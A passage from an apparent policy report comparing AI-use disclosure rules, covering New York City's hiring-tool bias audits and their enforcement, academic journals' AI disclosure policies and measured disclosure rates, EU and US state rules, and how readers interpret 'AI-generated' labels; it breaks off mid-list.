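Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The audits came from 31 organisations, and 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues examined 13 distinct audit reports in late 2023 and found only nine such ratios out of 386. These findings are closer than they look, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and needs only one low ratio to be counted in the 53%. The later collection was also much larger.

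The ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all applicants with missing data belonged to the same group and that the tool selected either none or all of them. Suppose the example above also included 20 applicants of unknown group. If all 20 belonged to group A and the tool rejected them, the group's selection rate would be 30 out of 120, or 25%, and its impact ratio would be 0.5. If the tool selected all 20, the rate would be 50 out of 120, or about 42%, and the ratio would be about 0.83. The true ratio could therefore be above or below 0.8, even though the published one is 0.6.

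When the researchers applied this method to real audits that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since these applicants probably don't all come from one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share would fall to 28%.

Even a complete audit may not describe the employer that posted it. Employers that use the same tool can pool their data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' results. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. In 62% of the audits they couldn't identify the job, so an applicant for a nursing job might be reading results for software engineers.

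Auditors can use test data when there is not enough real data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. The resulting ratios could not show how the tool treats real people.

### What applicants could find

To see what an ordinary applicant would find, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for notices and audits. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

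These numbers cannot show how many employers broke the law. An employer may have posted nothing because:

- it does not use an AEDT;
- it uses one but has not heard of the law;
- it has decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit but is keeping it private to avoid legal risk;
- it sends its notice by email or post;
- it has put the documents somewhere hard to find.

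An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) but withholds its audit is breaking the law. From outside, it looks the same as an employer that has no AEDT or one that emails its notices, though neither of those is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. The students never submitted applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the study may not reflect hiring for lower-paid jobs.

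The replies to a follow-up survey suggest that the definition of an AEDT explains many of the missing notices. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. Only a small minority of the employers contacted replied, and nobody could check their answers.

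There is also some evidence that employers withhold unfavourable audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but an audit showing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. If employers hide bad results, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

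The notices and audit reports were hard to find even when they existed. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Some employers put them in the website's footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or a downloadable PDF. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. Real applicants would probably do worse, since the students had training and knew what to look for.

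Some of the documents were also confusing. One employer published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer above it that its tool was not an AEDT. In several statements that the students mistook for notices, companies said that they did not use AEDTs or did not rely solely on them. Not relying solely on an AEDT does not exempt a company, because the law also applies when the tool's output is given the most weight. Only three notices mentioned the types of data that the tool used, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audit reports explained enough for an applicant to make a decision. The law does not even require auditors to explain that a lower ratio means a bigger gap between groups.

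### Enforcement

The city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and why they suspect a violation. Applicants who never received a notice have the most reason to complain, but they usually don't know that a tool was used, let alone its name.

Complaints that people did make could easily get lost. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about AEDTs never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC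 Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out bias audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the Department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The Department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The Department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

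The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most test calls were misdirected and a missing notice does not prove a violation. The Department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to clarify how to complain, train its staff, track complaints and consult the technology office. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it said it might look into some of them.

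Accounts differ on whether the Department can look for violations proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive investigations but that the Department rarely conducts them.

The Department's approach may be changing. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the Department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. It advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools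 affect employees.

The Department promised the Comptroller that it would interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This could matter especially for employers that call their AI one input among several, because an investigator who watches recruiters at work might see how much weight they give a score, which an applicant cannot see from a website.

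## What do academic journals require, and how much AI use is disclosed?

Most leading journals now require authors to disclose AI use. Up to early 2025, authors seem to have done so for only two or three percent of the papers that show signs of AI help. Researchers can estimate how often AI use goes undisclosed because papers are public and large language models (LLMs) favour certain words. But a reader who finds no disclosure in a paper can't tell whether AI was used, just as a New York job applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer uses AI.

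### Who discloses to whom

Editors and reviewers can see an author's AI-use disclosure when they decide whether to publish a paper, but readers see it only if it appears in the published version. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), a report from the publishers' trade association STM, advises publishers to decide separately which uses authors must declare to editors and reviewers and which to readers. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields. Most of those that require disclosure ask for it in the paper itself, usually in the methods section or the acknowledgements. A few ask for it in the submission system or the cover letter, where readers won't see it.

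Authors can be affected people too. If a reviewer pastes a manuscript into a chatbot, or a publisher screens submissions with AI, a tool the author did not choose may influence whether the paper appears. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that computing societies have added guidelines for reviewers to their AI policies. But the disclosure counts below cover only what authors say about their own papers. He and Bu left out policies on reviewers, so their figures don't show how many journals tell authors about AI in peer review.

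### Which uses authors must disclose

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on good practice, both issued guidelines that bar AI tools from authorship and require researchers to declare using them. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley, three of the largest publishers, have also updated their rules on acceptable AI use, disclosure and responsibility, according to He and Bu. The journal *Science* allows AI help with writing if authors clearly declare it.

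When He and Bu collected policies in January 2025, 3,556 of the 5,114 journals required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy the researchers could find. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%.

Many of these rules are vague about what counts as adequate disclosure. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society, lets authors create content with generative AI if they fully disclose it, and tells anyone who is unsure to disclose. Its sample statement says that ChatGPT generated "sections of this Work, including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author who copied that sentence would satisfy the policy without letting readers know whether ChatGPT had written a caption or produced the data. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading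 computer science conferences had policies, and that 21 of those policies refer to the ACM's. None of the four major computing societies specifies which details a disclosure must include.

Journals usually exempt language editing from AI disclosure. In *Classifying AI use in writing for publication*, an article for nurses who write for journals, Saver reports that most journals require disclosure except for basic spelling and grammar checks. STM took a similar position in its 2023 guidelines. Its 2025 classification divides AI use in preparing a manuscript into nine activities, and its notes mark only language improvement as not needing disclosure. The classification leaves the rules to each publisher.

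| Activity | Example | What the label does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the language | running a grammar checker on text that people mainly wrote | generating or summarising text |
| Drafting content | generating text from a prompt, or significantly rewriting it | simple spelling and grammar checks |
| Translating the manuscript | translating a draft for publication | translating source documents for the research |
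| Making illustrations | a picture of farmers in an ancient society | images of real data |
| Tidying the presentation of data | formatting a dataset | changing the data |
| Visualising data | generating a graph | using traditional statistical software |
| Tidying code | making code more readable | changing what the code does |
| Finding references | suggesting related articles | inventing references |
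| Passing off AI output as original data | an invented set of results | research on AI output itself |

The 2023 guidelines recommend banning the activity in the last row. For an honest author, the hardest distinction is between improving the language and drafting. An author might write a rough paragraph and ask an LLM to make it clearer. If the LLM only corrects the grammar, she need not disclose it, but if it rewrites the paragraph significantly, it has drafted content, and her journal may well require disclosure. The same prompt can produce either result, and STM doesn't say how much has to change before an edit becomes a rewrite.

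Summarising is also hard to classify. An AI summary of another paper's argument counts as drafting if it goes into the manuscript. If an author reads AI summaries of fifty papers and then writes her literature review without AI, the classification doesn't apply, because it excludes AI use in the research process. Yet those summaries could easily influence the paper more, since they determine which findings she knows about.

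Researchers mostly seem comfortable with the exemption for language. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point when respondents imagined that the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely, and fell by nearly as much when they imagined the author doing most of the work. Respondents cared how much the AI did as well as which task it did, and a label like "editing" only gives the task. They were volunteers from one field, so other readers may think differently.

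Language editing may not always be harmless. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, compared engineering abstracts published after ChatGPT's release with the earlier trend. Words that soften a claim, such as "may", appeared 13% less often than the trend predicted, and words that strengthen one, such as "clearly", appeared 20% more often. The study has no comparison group and can't separate editing from drafting, so editing may not be responsible. But if an editing tool changed "may reduce corrosion" to "clearly reduces corrosion", it would change the paper's claim, and the author might not have to disclose it if the journal exempts language editing.

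### How much authors disclose

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with writing. They found such statements in 76, or about 0.1%. The share rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. They estimate that in the first quarter of 2025, 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, which would be a disclosure rate of about 2.5%.

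The count may be somewhat low because it covers only statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, and the second most common place journals ask for a disclosure is just before the reference list. The sample also overrepresents open-access publishers, whose papers are easier to download.

Journal policies made little visible difference to AI use or disclosure. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Two-thirds of the papers with disclosures appeared in journals with policies, close to the share of journals that had one, so there is no obvious sign that policies made authors more likely to disclose. The evidence is weak because there were only 76 disclosures and some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in progress.

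The estimate of AI use comes from the adjectives in 5.2 million abstracts. The method treats the abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing and finds the proportions that best fit the observed word frequencies. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose people use "pivotal" twice in every 10,000 words, LLMs use it 22 times, and this year's abstracts use it 6 times. If LLMs wrote a fifth of the text, we would expect 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 2 = 6 uses, so the estimate is 20%.

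That answer depends on how often "pivotal" appears in human-written and AI-assisted text, and both rates may have changed. If people have picked up the word from reading AI-assisted papers and now use it 4 times in 10,000 words, the true share is about 11%. If authors have learned to delete telltale words, so that AI-assisted text contains "pivotal" only 12 times in 10,000 words, the true share is 40%. He and Bu add that the method can misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI writing. Three other detection methods gave similar trends, but two of them also rely on word frequencies and could share the same errors.

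*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) gives a main estimate that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 had AI help. The researchers counted telltale words in 207,111 papers. Papers from before 2020 gave them the rate for unassisted writing, and 392 papers that disclosed LLM use gave them the rate for assisted writing. The estimate also depends on how often astronomers would use these words today if LLMs didn't exist. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers tried three assumptions. One raises the estimate to about 80%, and the lowest figure in any of their checks is 36%.

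Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed AI use. This implies that about 1.5% of the papers that used AI disclosed it, or just over 2% if the lowest estimate of use is right. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of a disclosure. If 54 of every 100 papers had AI help and one disclosed it, then 53 of the 99 papers without a disclosure also had help.

These gaps do not show that most authors break the rules. Word counts can't distinguish an LLM that polished an author's sentences from one that wrote them, and many journals don't require authors to disclose polishing. The study by He and Bu found 39 papers without a disclosure for every paper with one. Some of the papers without a disclosure presumably complied with their journal's policy, but nobody knows how many.

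### Why the figures differ by field

Other counts of disclosures are much higher. Cokyasar also searched a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles. In *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* and *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami, at the research group Epoch AI, counted acknowledgements in papers posted online, usually before peer review. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) reviewed 152 new preprints in two branches of mathematics by hand. Mohapatra and Pruthi used an LLM to extract disclosures from papers at two conferences, EMNLP (language processing) and ICLR (machine learning).

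| Papers | Share of all papers with a disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields, 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% | He and Bu |
| Astronomy preprints, 2025 | 0.81% | Saad and Ting |
| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% | Cokyasar |
| Biology preprints | 17% | Abrishami |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | 25% | Abrishami |
| Preprints in two branches of mathematics, September 2026 | 40% | De Bie |
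| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

These are shares of all papers, including papers that didn't use AI, so they are not disclosure rates. The journal, astronomy and engineering figures cover only AI help with writing, while the mathematics and conference figures also include help with the research.

Some of the spread comes from when each share was measured. The share for mathematics rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% four months later. Disclosure is also rising in astronomy, from a much lower base. Saad and Ting found 153 disclosures in papers from 2025 and 175 in the first half of 2026 alone.

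Disclosure also depends heavily on whether anyone asks for it. One publisher accounts for four in five of the engineering disclosures, which suggests that its authors disclose because its process prompts them to. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let them use either the main text or a submission checklist. This may partly explain ICLR's higher figure, though the EMNLP sample includes only accepted papers. When De Bie emailed all 152 preprints' authors to ask for a statement, several of the 33 who replied promised to add one. Springer has told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie serves that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

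Mathematicians also report using AI for different things than ICLR authors do. Of the 61 preprints in the De Bie sample that disclosed AI use, 53 reported using it for the mathematics and 8 only for language, typesetting or figures. At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosures mentioned editing the paper. An author whose proof depends on an idea from an LLM can hardly call that language editing, and no disclosure exemption covers it. In the Abrishami count for August, 6% of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

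### What the statements contain

The uses that authors disclose most often are the ones readers care about least. Besides editing, 16.1% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned creating or editing code, and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the task with the highest score in the survey. This may be harmless, because editing is probably far more common than generating data, but authors may also prefer to report uses that nobody minds. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which drew on a general collection of research papers, shows a similar pattern. Of 150 disclosure statements, 71% reported help with preparing the manuscript, 21% reported other help with the research process, and 11% reported no AI use.

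In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of computer scientists wanted authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23% of AI-use disclosures at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP included a statement of responsibility. Most EMNLP disclosures were one or two sentences long.

Almost half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks that the authors had not used AI for, the detail that survey respondents considered least necessary. Such a list can prevent a wrong inference if it is true. The researchers found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. It states that an LLM polished the language but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that the authors take full responsibility. A detector flagged the statement as AI-generated. Judged only by its contents, this is one of the better disclosures in the collection. Some of the 95 teams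 may have used AI in this way, but a reader can't tell which.

A specific statement is harder to copy than a generic one. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), in which a computer scientist argues that journals should urgently require detailed disclosure, begins with a specific statement. It names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists the model's tasks, including searching for legal precedents, finding words that the author could define but not recall, and helping with the bibliography. It also states that a human wrote all of the text. Readers still don't learn how often the model's facts were wrong.

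De Bie recommends that mathematicians go further and say which section, theorem or lemma the AI worked on, and whether it explored ideas, proved results or reviewed them. Such detail helps because "proofreading", for example, could mean checking the spelling or checking the proof in a mathematics paper.

### Why authors under-report

The most innocent explanation for nondisclosure is that the thresholds are unclear. An author who is unsure whether an LLM edited or rewrote a paragraph can reasonably decide that no disclosure is necessary, and He and Bu think that many authors don't know the new policies well. In a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues (2025), which Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, some didn't disclose because they judged their use appropriate or felt that using AI had become normal. Publishers may eventually agree on clearer thresholds. STM's classification has led to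 a consultation on a global standard for reporting AI use, according to Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens*.

He and Bu suggest that authors also fear harsher reviews and doubts about their originality if they disclose AI use. They cite Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), which concluded that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), who found evidence that people judge others more harshly for using AI. Authors who don't disclose face little risk, because the word-frequency methods estimate AI use across large groups of papers and can't show that any particular author used it.

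Disclosure does not always reduce trust, however. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) in which readers judged research abstracts with different disclosures. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about who or what had written it. A disclosure ended this speculation and increased trust. Abstracts that people wrote and an LLM edited got the highest ratings for clarity, while abstracts that an LLM wrote entirely got the lowest for quality and trust.

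The experiments need not conflict, since readers may distrust a person who admits to using AI and still prefer a labelled text to one of uncertain origin. But if the penalty grows with the AI's share of the work, authors have a reason to disclose light editing and to describe heavier use as light editing. An editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics* who blogs as telescoper (2026) reports in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* that authors who declare using LLMs understate how much they used them. This is one editor's experience, but it matters for the estimates above, which treat every disclosure as accurate.

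Disclosing AI translation or editing can disadvantage authors who write in a second language, because it may reveal to reviewers that they are not native speakers. Mohapatra and Pruthi therefore suggest hiding these disclosures during peer review. Second-language authors may also have the most AI use to disclose, since He and Bu found that signs of AI writing grew faster in papers from countries where English is not the main language.

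Some authors seem to hide their AI use deliberately. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reports evidence of concealment and argues that publishers should make disclosure mandatory, because voluntary disclosure has not kept pace with use. In astronomy, the excess of telltale words in AI-assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026, which Saad and Ting attribute to authors adapting to the words that reveal AI use. The decline is weak evidence of intent, since an author who cuts "delve" may simply dislike the word, but it does make undisclosed use harder to detect.

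Authors may also fail to disclose AI contributions because they don't remember them. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, argues that writers and scholars will insist their ideas are their own, but that research suggests they may not be able to tell. Suppose a researcher discusses a draft with a chatbot over several weeks and later writes the final version alone. She may believe that an argument the chatbot suggested was her own, and could sincerely sign a statement that AI only edited her prose. A saved record of the conversation might correct that mistake, but clearer rules or a promise not to penalize disclosure would not.

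## How do the three sets of rules compare?

The EU AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and academic journals' AI policies differ in most details, but all three start by having someone with a stake in the answer judge how much the AI matters. Software companies decide whether their systems are high-risk, employers decide whether their tools are automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), and authors decide whether an LLM edited a paragraph or drafted it. If they judge that the AI matters little, they have to disclose less, or nothing.

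Journal policies vary, so the last column describes a typical leading journal that has one.

| Question | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 | Journal policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers disclosure? | Using a high-risk system in a decision about a person | Using a tool whose output stands alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules people | Using AI for more than basic language editing |
| Who judges whether the trigger applies? | The provider, usually a software company | The employer | The author |
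| Who is told? | The person whose case it is; also workers and their representatives | Candidates who live in the city; anyone who finds the audit summary | Readers, or sometimes only editors and reviewers |
| When? | Notice: no fixed deadline. Explanation: on request, after an adverse decision | At least ten business days before use | At submission; readers see it on publication |
| Must the task be stated? | Not in the notice; the explanation covers the AI's role | Only the qualifications and characteristics the tool will use | Usually, but a broad label may do |
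| Must influence be stated? | Not explicitly | No | No |
| Must reliability be stated? | Not explicitly | Only selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Rarely |
| Must recourse be stated? | No, though a recital recommends mentioning the right to an explanation | How to request an alternative process, which the employer may refuse | No |
| Who checks? | Market surveillance authorities | An independent auditor checks the tool; the city acts mainly on complaints | Editors, reviewers and readers |
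| What is the penalty? | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Rejection, correction or retraction |

None of the three sets of rules requires institutions to tell people how much the AI changed the outcome. Under the EU and New York rules, whether people must be told about the AI at all depends on its influence, or a proxy for it. An employer may have to notify applicants because its tool has a large influence on hiring, but the employer doesn't have to tell them how large that influence is.

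### Who judges first

Suppose an asylum office, a New York employer and a researcher all use the same software to summarise documents. The asylum office uses it on interviews, and the provider has classed it as preparatory. The employer uses it on resumes and concludes that a prose summary is not a score or a ranking. The researcher uses it to summarise fifty papers before writing a literature review, a use that falls outside the publishers' classification of AI use in preparing manuscripts. The summaries could have changed the result in all three cases. The asylum applicant and the job applicant may never learn that the software was used, and the journal's readers will learn of it only if the journal's own policy covers research tasks.

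The three sets of rules leave the decision to different parties, and the EU rules leave it to the one that knows least about how people will use the output. A provider has to classify its system before anyone uses it. An employer, by contrast, can watch its recruiters work, and an author knows what she asked the LLM to do, even if she later forgets where an idea came from.

Employers, providers and authors also have different reasons to put their AI in a lower category. A New York employer that accepts that its tool is an AEDT has to pay for an audit and publish results that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination case. A provider that calls its system high-risk takes on conformity checks and may lose customers who don't want the deployer's duties. Authors who report heavier use mostly risk a harsher review. They also gain less from choosing the lower category, because they usually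 still have to make a milder statement, such as "we used AI to improve the language", while an employer would make none.

Employers can also describe the AI's role in ways that fit either judgement. Pinnacle's notice to applicants, *Use of AI in Recruiting*, describes AI-generated information as "one factor considered" in hiring. That would be true whether the information counted for 5% of the decision or 60%. Under the New York rule, that difference would determine whether the employer needs an audit.

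Institutions have to make the first judgement about their own AI, because no regulator could inspect every piece of hiring software before an employer switched it on. People assess their own taxes too, but a tax office often has the employer's record of the same wages and can compare the two. A low judgement about AI is a problem mainly when nobody else can see or test it, and the three sets of rules differ on whether anyone can.

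### Can anyone check a low judgement?

The EU has the best answer on paper. A provider that judges its system's risk to be low and claims an exemption no longer has to tell the affected person, but it must still inform the regulator by documenting its reasons and registering the system. This is an exception to the pattern, but it is weaker than it looks, because an official who reviews the provider's file will probably compare the described task with the European Commission's examples, as the provider has already done.

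Of the three sets of rules, only New York City's gives affected people and other outsiders figures on how a tool treats people, through public audits. But an auditor starts work only after an employer accepts that the law applies, and an employer that decides its tool is not an automated employment decision tool files nothing. Even the State Comptroller's recheck covered only employers that had already published audits, so scrutiny has fallen on employers that acknowledged their AI mattered to employment decisions.

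Publishing has the harshest penalty for an individual. In 2023 IOP Publishing retracted a paper in *Physica Scripta* after a reader noticed the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, in the text. The authors had not declared using ChatGPT. Readers learn from a retraction notice what the authors left out, whereas a rejected applicant learns nothing from a fine paid to New York City. But an author who deletes the stray words runs little risk of being caught.

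### Newer state rules

Three US states have set quite different triggers for disclosure. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and several other employment decisions, regardless of how much the AI matters. California's regulations start on 1 January 2027 and apply only if the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it does not do so if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which starts the same day, sets a threshold between the other two. It covers output that is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome, but excludes "incidental, trivial, or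 clerical uses". It also excludes AI that summarises information for human review, unless the system produces a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision.

Illinois requires employers to give notice of AI use without first asking them to judge how much the AI influences a decision. Colorado's law, like the EU exemption, assumes that summarising is a minor task. Choosing what to leave out of a summary is arguably an inference about what matters, but the law doesn't settle this.

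California requires the most detail. Before using a covered tool, a business must tell people what type of output it produces, how the business uses that output, whether it is the sole factor, and what part a human plays. This notice comes closer to a statement of influence than anything else in the table. But a business must give it only after concluding that the AI substantially replaced a person, so applicants learn the most about the tools whose influence is easiest to guess. Colorado requires a business to disclose in advance only that it uses such a tool and how to learn more. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the business must also describe in plain language the role the tool played.

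Colorado may also make it harder for a business to defend a judgement that its AI had little influence. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), rules that the attorney general proposed in August would presume that an AI output is a material influence if it constrains the set of options or sets a threshold. The draft offered two versions of the test. Both let a business rebut the presumption by showing independent human judgement, though one version makes this easier, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026). An employer whose software rejects everyone below a cut-off score would have to produce evidence of what its recruiters did to rebut the presumption. A summarising tool that sets no cut-off would probably not trigger it.

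The rules were still an interim draft on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also delay the start of the law itself, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

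### Different notices for different places

When rules differ by location, a company can write a specific notice for the places that require one and a vague notice for everyone else. Dataminr explains in its *Notice Regarding Automated Employment Decision Tools in New York City* that its tools help recruiters by "suggesting or highlighting candidates". The company describes the notice as a supplement containing the information that New York City requires, so an applicant in Chicago would have little reason to open it.

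In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, Brackin (2026) looked for this pattern in the privacy policies of 123 major companies, collected in January 2026. Three LLMs from different developers sorted each passage by topic. A disclosure counted if a company gave specific details of a practice in a regional section, such as one for Californians, without equivalent details in the general text. For example, Thomson Reuters told all readers that its services "may constitute a 'sale'" of personal information under some local laws. In its California section, it confirmed that it sold ten of the twelve categories of data that the state's law defines.

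Brackin found 282 potential instances at 77 companies, or 63% of the sample. Most concern collecting, sharing or selling data, and 34 concern automated decisions. A stricter count, limited to two kinds of practice for which the method could be compared with human annotators, gives 138 instances at 54 companies.

Brackin rightly calls the work "hypothesis-generating". The rules for sorting passages were developed on the same 123 policies used for the counts. Nobody has measured whether readers skip sections labelled for other places, although research on how people skim makes it likely. Most importantly, a company may really do different things in different places, in which case a regional section is the right place to say so. Outside evidence confirmed that the practice was global in only one of the 282 instances, at the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The figure for automated decisions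 is especially unreliable, because the paper places all 34 instances in EU sections in one passage and in sections for US states in another.

The case closest to hiring involves Northrop Grumman, a US defence contractor. According to Brackin, the company told US applicants that it used AI but that the technology was "not used to make automated decisions". It told applicants in the EU, the UK and some other countries that AI may assist with decisions "such as shortlisting candidates or ranking applications".

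Both statements can be true of the same system. Suppose, with invented figures, that software ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 40 applications and invites eight people. The company could maintain that the recruiter made every decision. But nobody read the application ranked 41st, and the applicant who sent it would want to know that software had ranked it there. She would at least know from the international wording that this was possible, but would reasonably infer from the US wording that it was not.

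The other possibility is that Northrop Grumman ranks applications only outside the United States, in which case the two notices accurately describe two different processes. Brackin considers this unlikely because the company recruits across jurisdictions, but did not verify that US applicants go through the same system. If this possibility is true, the company could remove the doubt with one sentence telling US applicants that AI does not rank them.

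The wording may have changed since January, as it apparently had before. The September 2024 version of Northrop Grumman's *International Applicant and Prospect Privacy Notices* mentions neither shortlisting nor ranking. It refers to AI only in a list of rights, which lets applicants in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Algeria object to decisions "made solely by automated systems" or ask for an explanation. The general privacy policy from Northrop Grumman (2022), last updated in March 2025, gives the same right to people in the same places but does not list it for Californians.

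US applicants do lose out by not having this right, as Brackin argues, but by less than the contrast between the notices suggests. To use the right, a British applicant whom software ranked 41st would first have to show that the decision was solely automated, and the company's description of AI as assisting would count against her. Compared with a US applicant, she mainly gains the information that AI may have ranked her.

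Brackin proposes that companies describe every practice that affects everyone in the main text and keep regional sections for procedures, such as how to opt out. This would take little work, since the companies have already written the sentences. But a company that now tells Californians something specific because the law requires it might respond by telling everyone as little as the law allows. The 18 companies in the sample with no regional sections disclosed an average of 3.9 of five major kinds of practice, slightly fewer than the 4.7 disclosed by companies that put specifics only in regional sections. This is weak evidence of that risk, since some of the 18 are smaller firms that may have less to disclose.

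## What do people infer when they are told that AI was used?

When a disclosure mentions AI but gives few details, readers guess the rest, and experiments suggest that their guesses depend on the wording. Many people take "AI-generated" to mean that AI wrote everything. If the label is "written by a human with AI assistance", they tend to assume that a person had the ideas and AI polished them.

Most researchers studying AI disclosures have measured only how much people trust the result, not what they believe the AI did. Suppose a news site states that AI translated an article. One reader understands this correctly and trusts the article less because she has seen bad translations. Another wrongly concludes that AI wrote the article, but trusts it as much as before. Researchers who asked only about trust would find an effect on the first reader and miss the second reader's misunderstanding.

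### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

The best evidence on this phrase comes from Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). In the second of two experiments, about 3,000 people in the US and UK each rated ten news headlines, some of them written by ChatGPT. One group saw no labels. Four groups saw labels on the ChatGPT headlines, and three of these also read a definition of "AI-generated":

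- a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style;
- a journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft;
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

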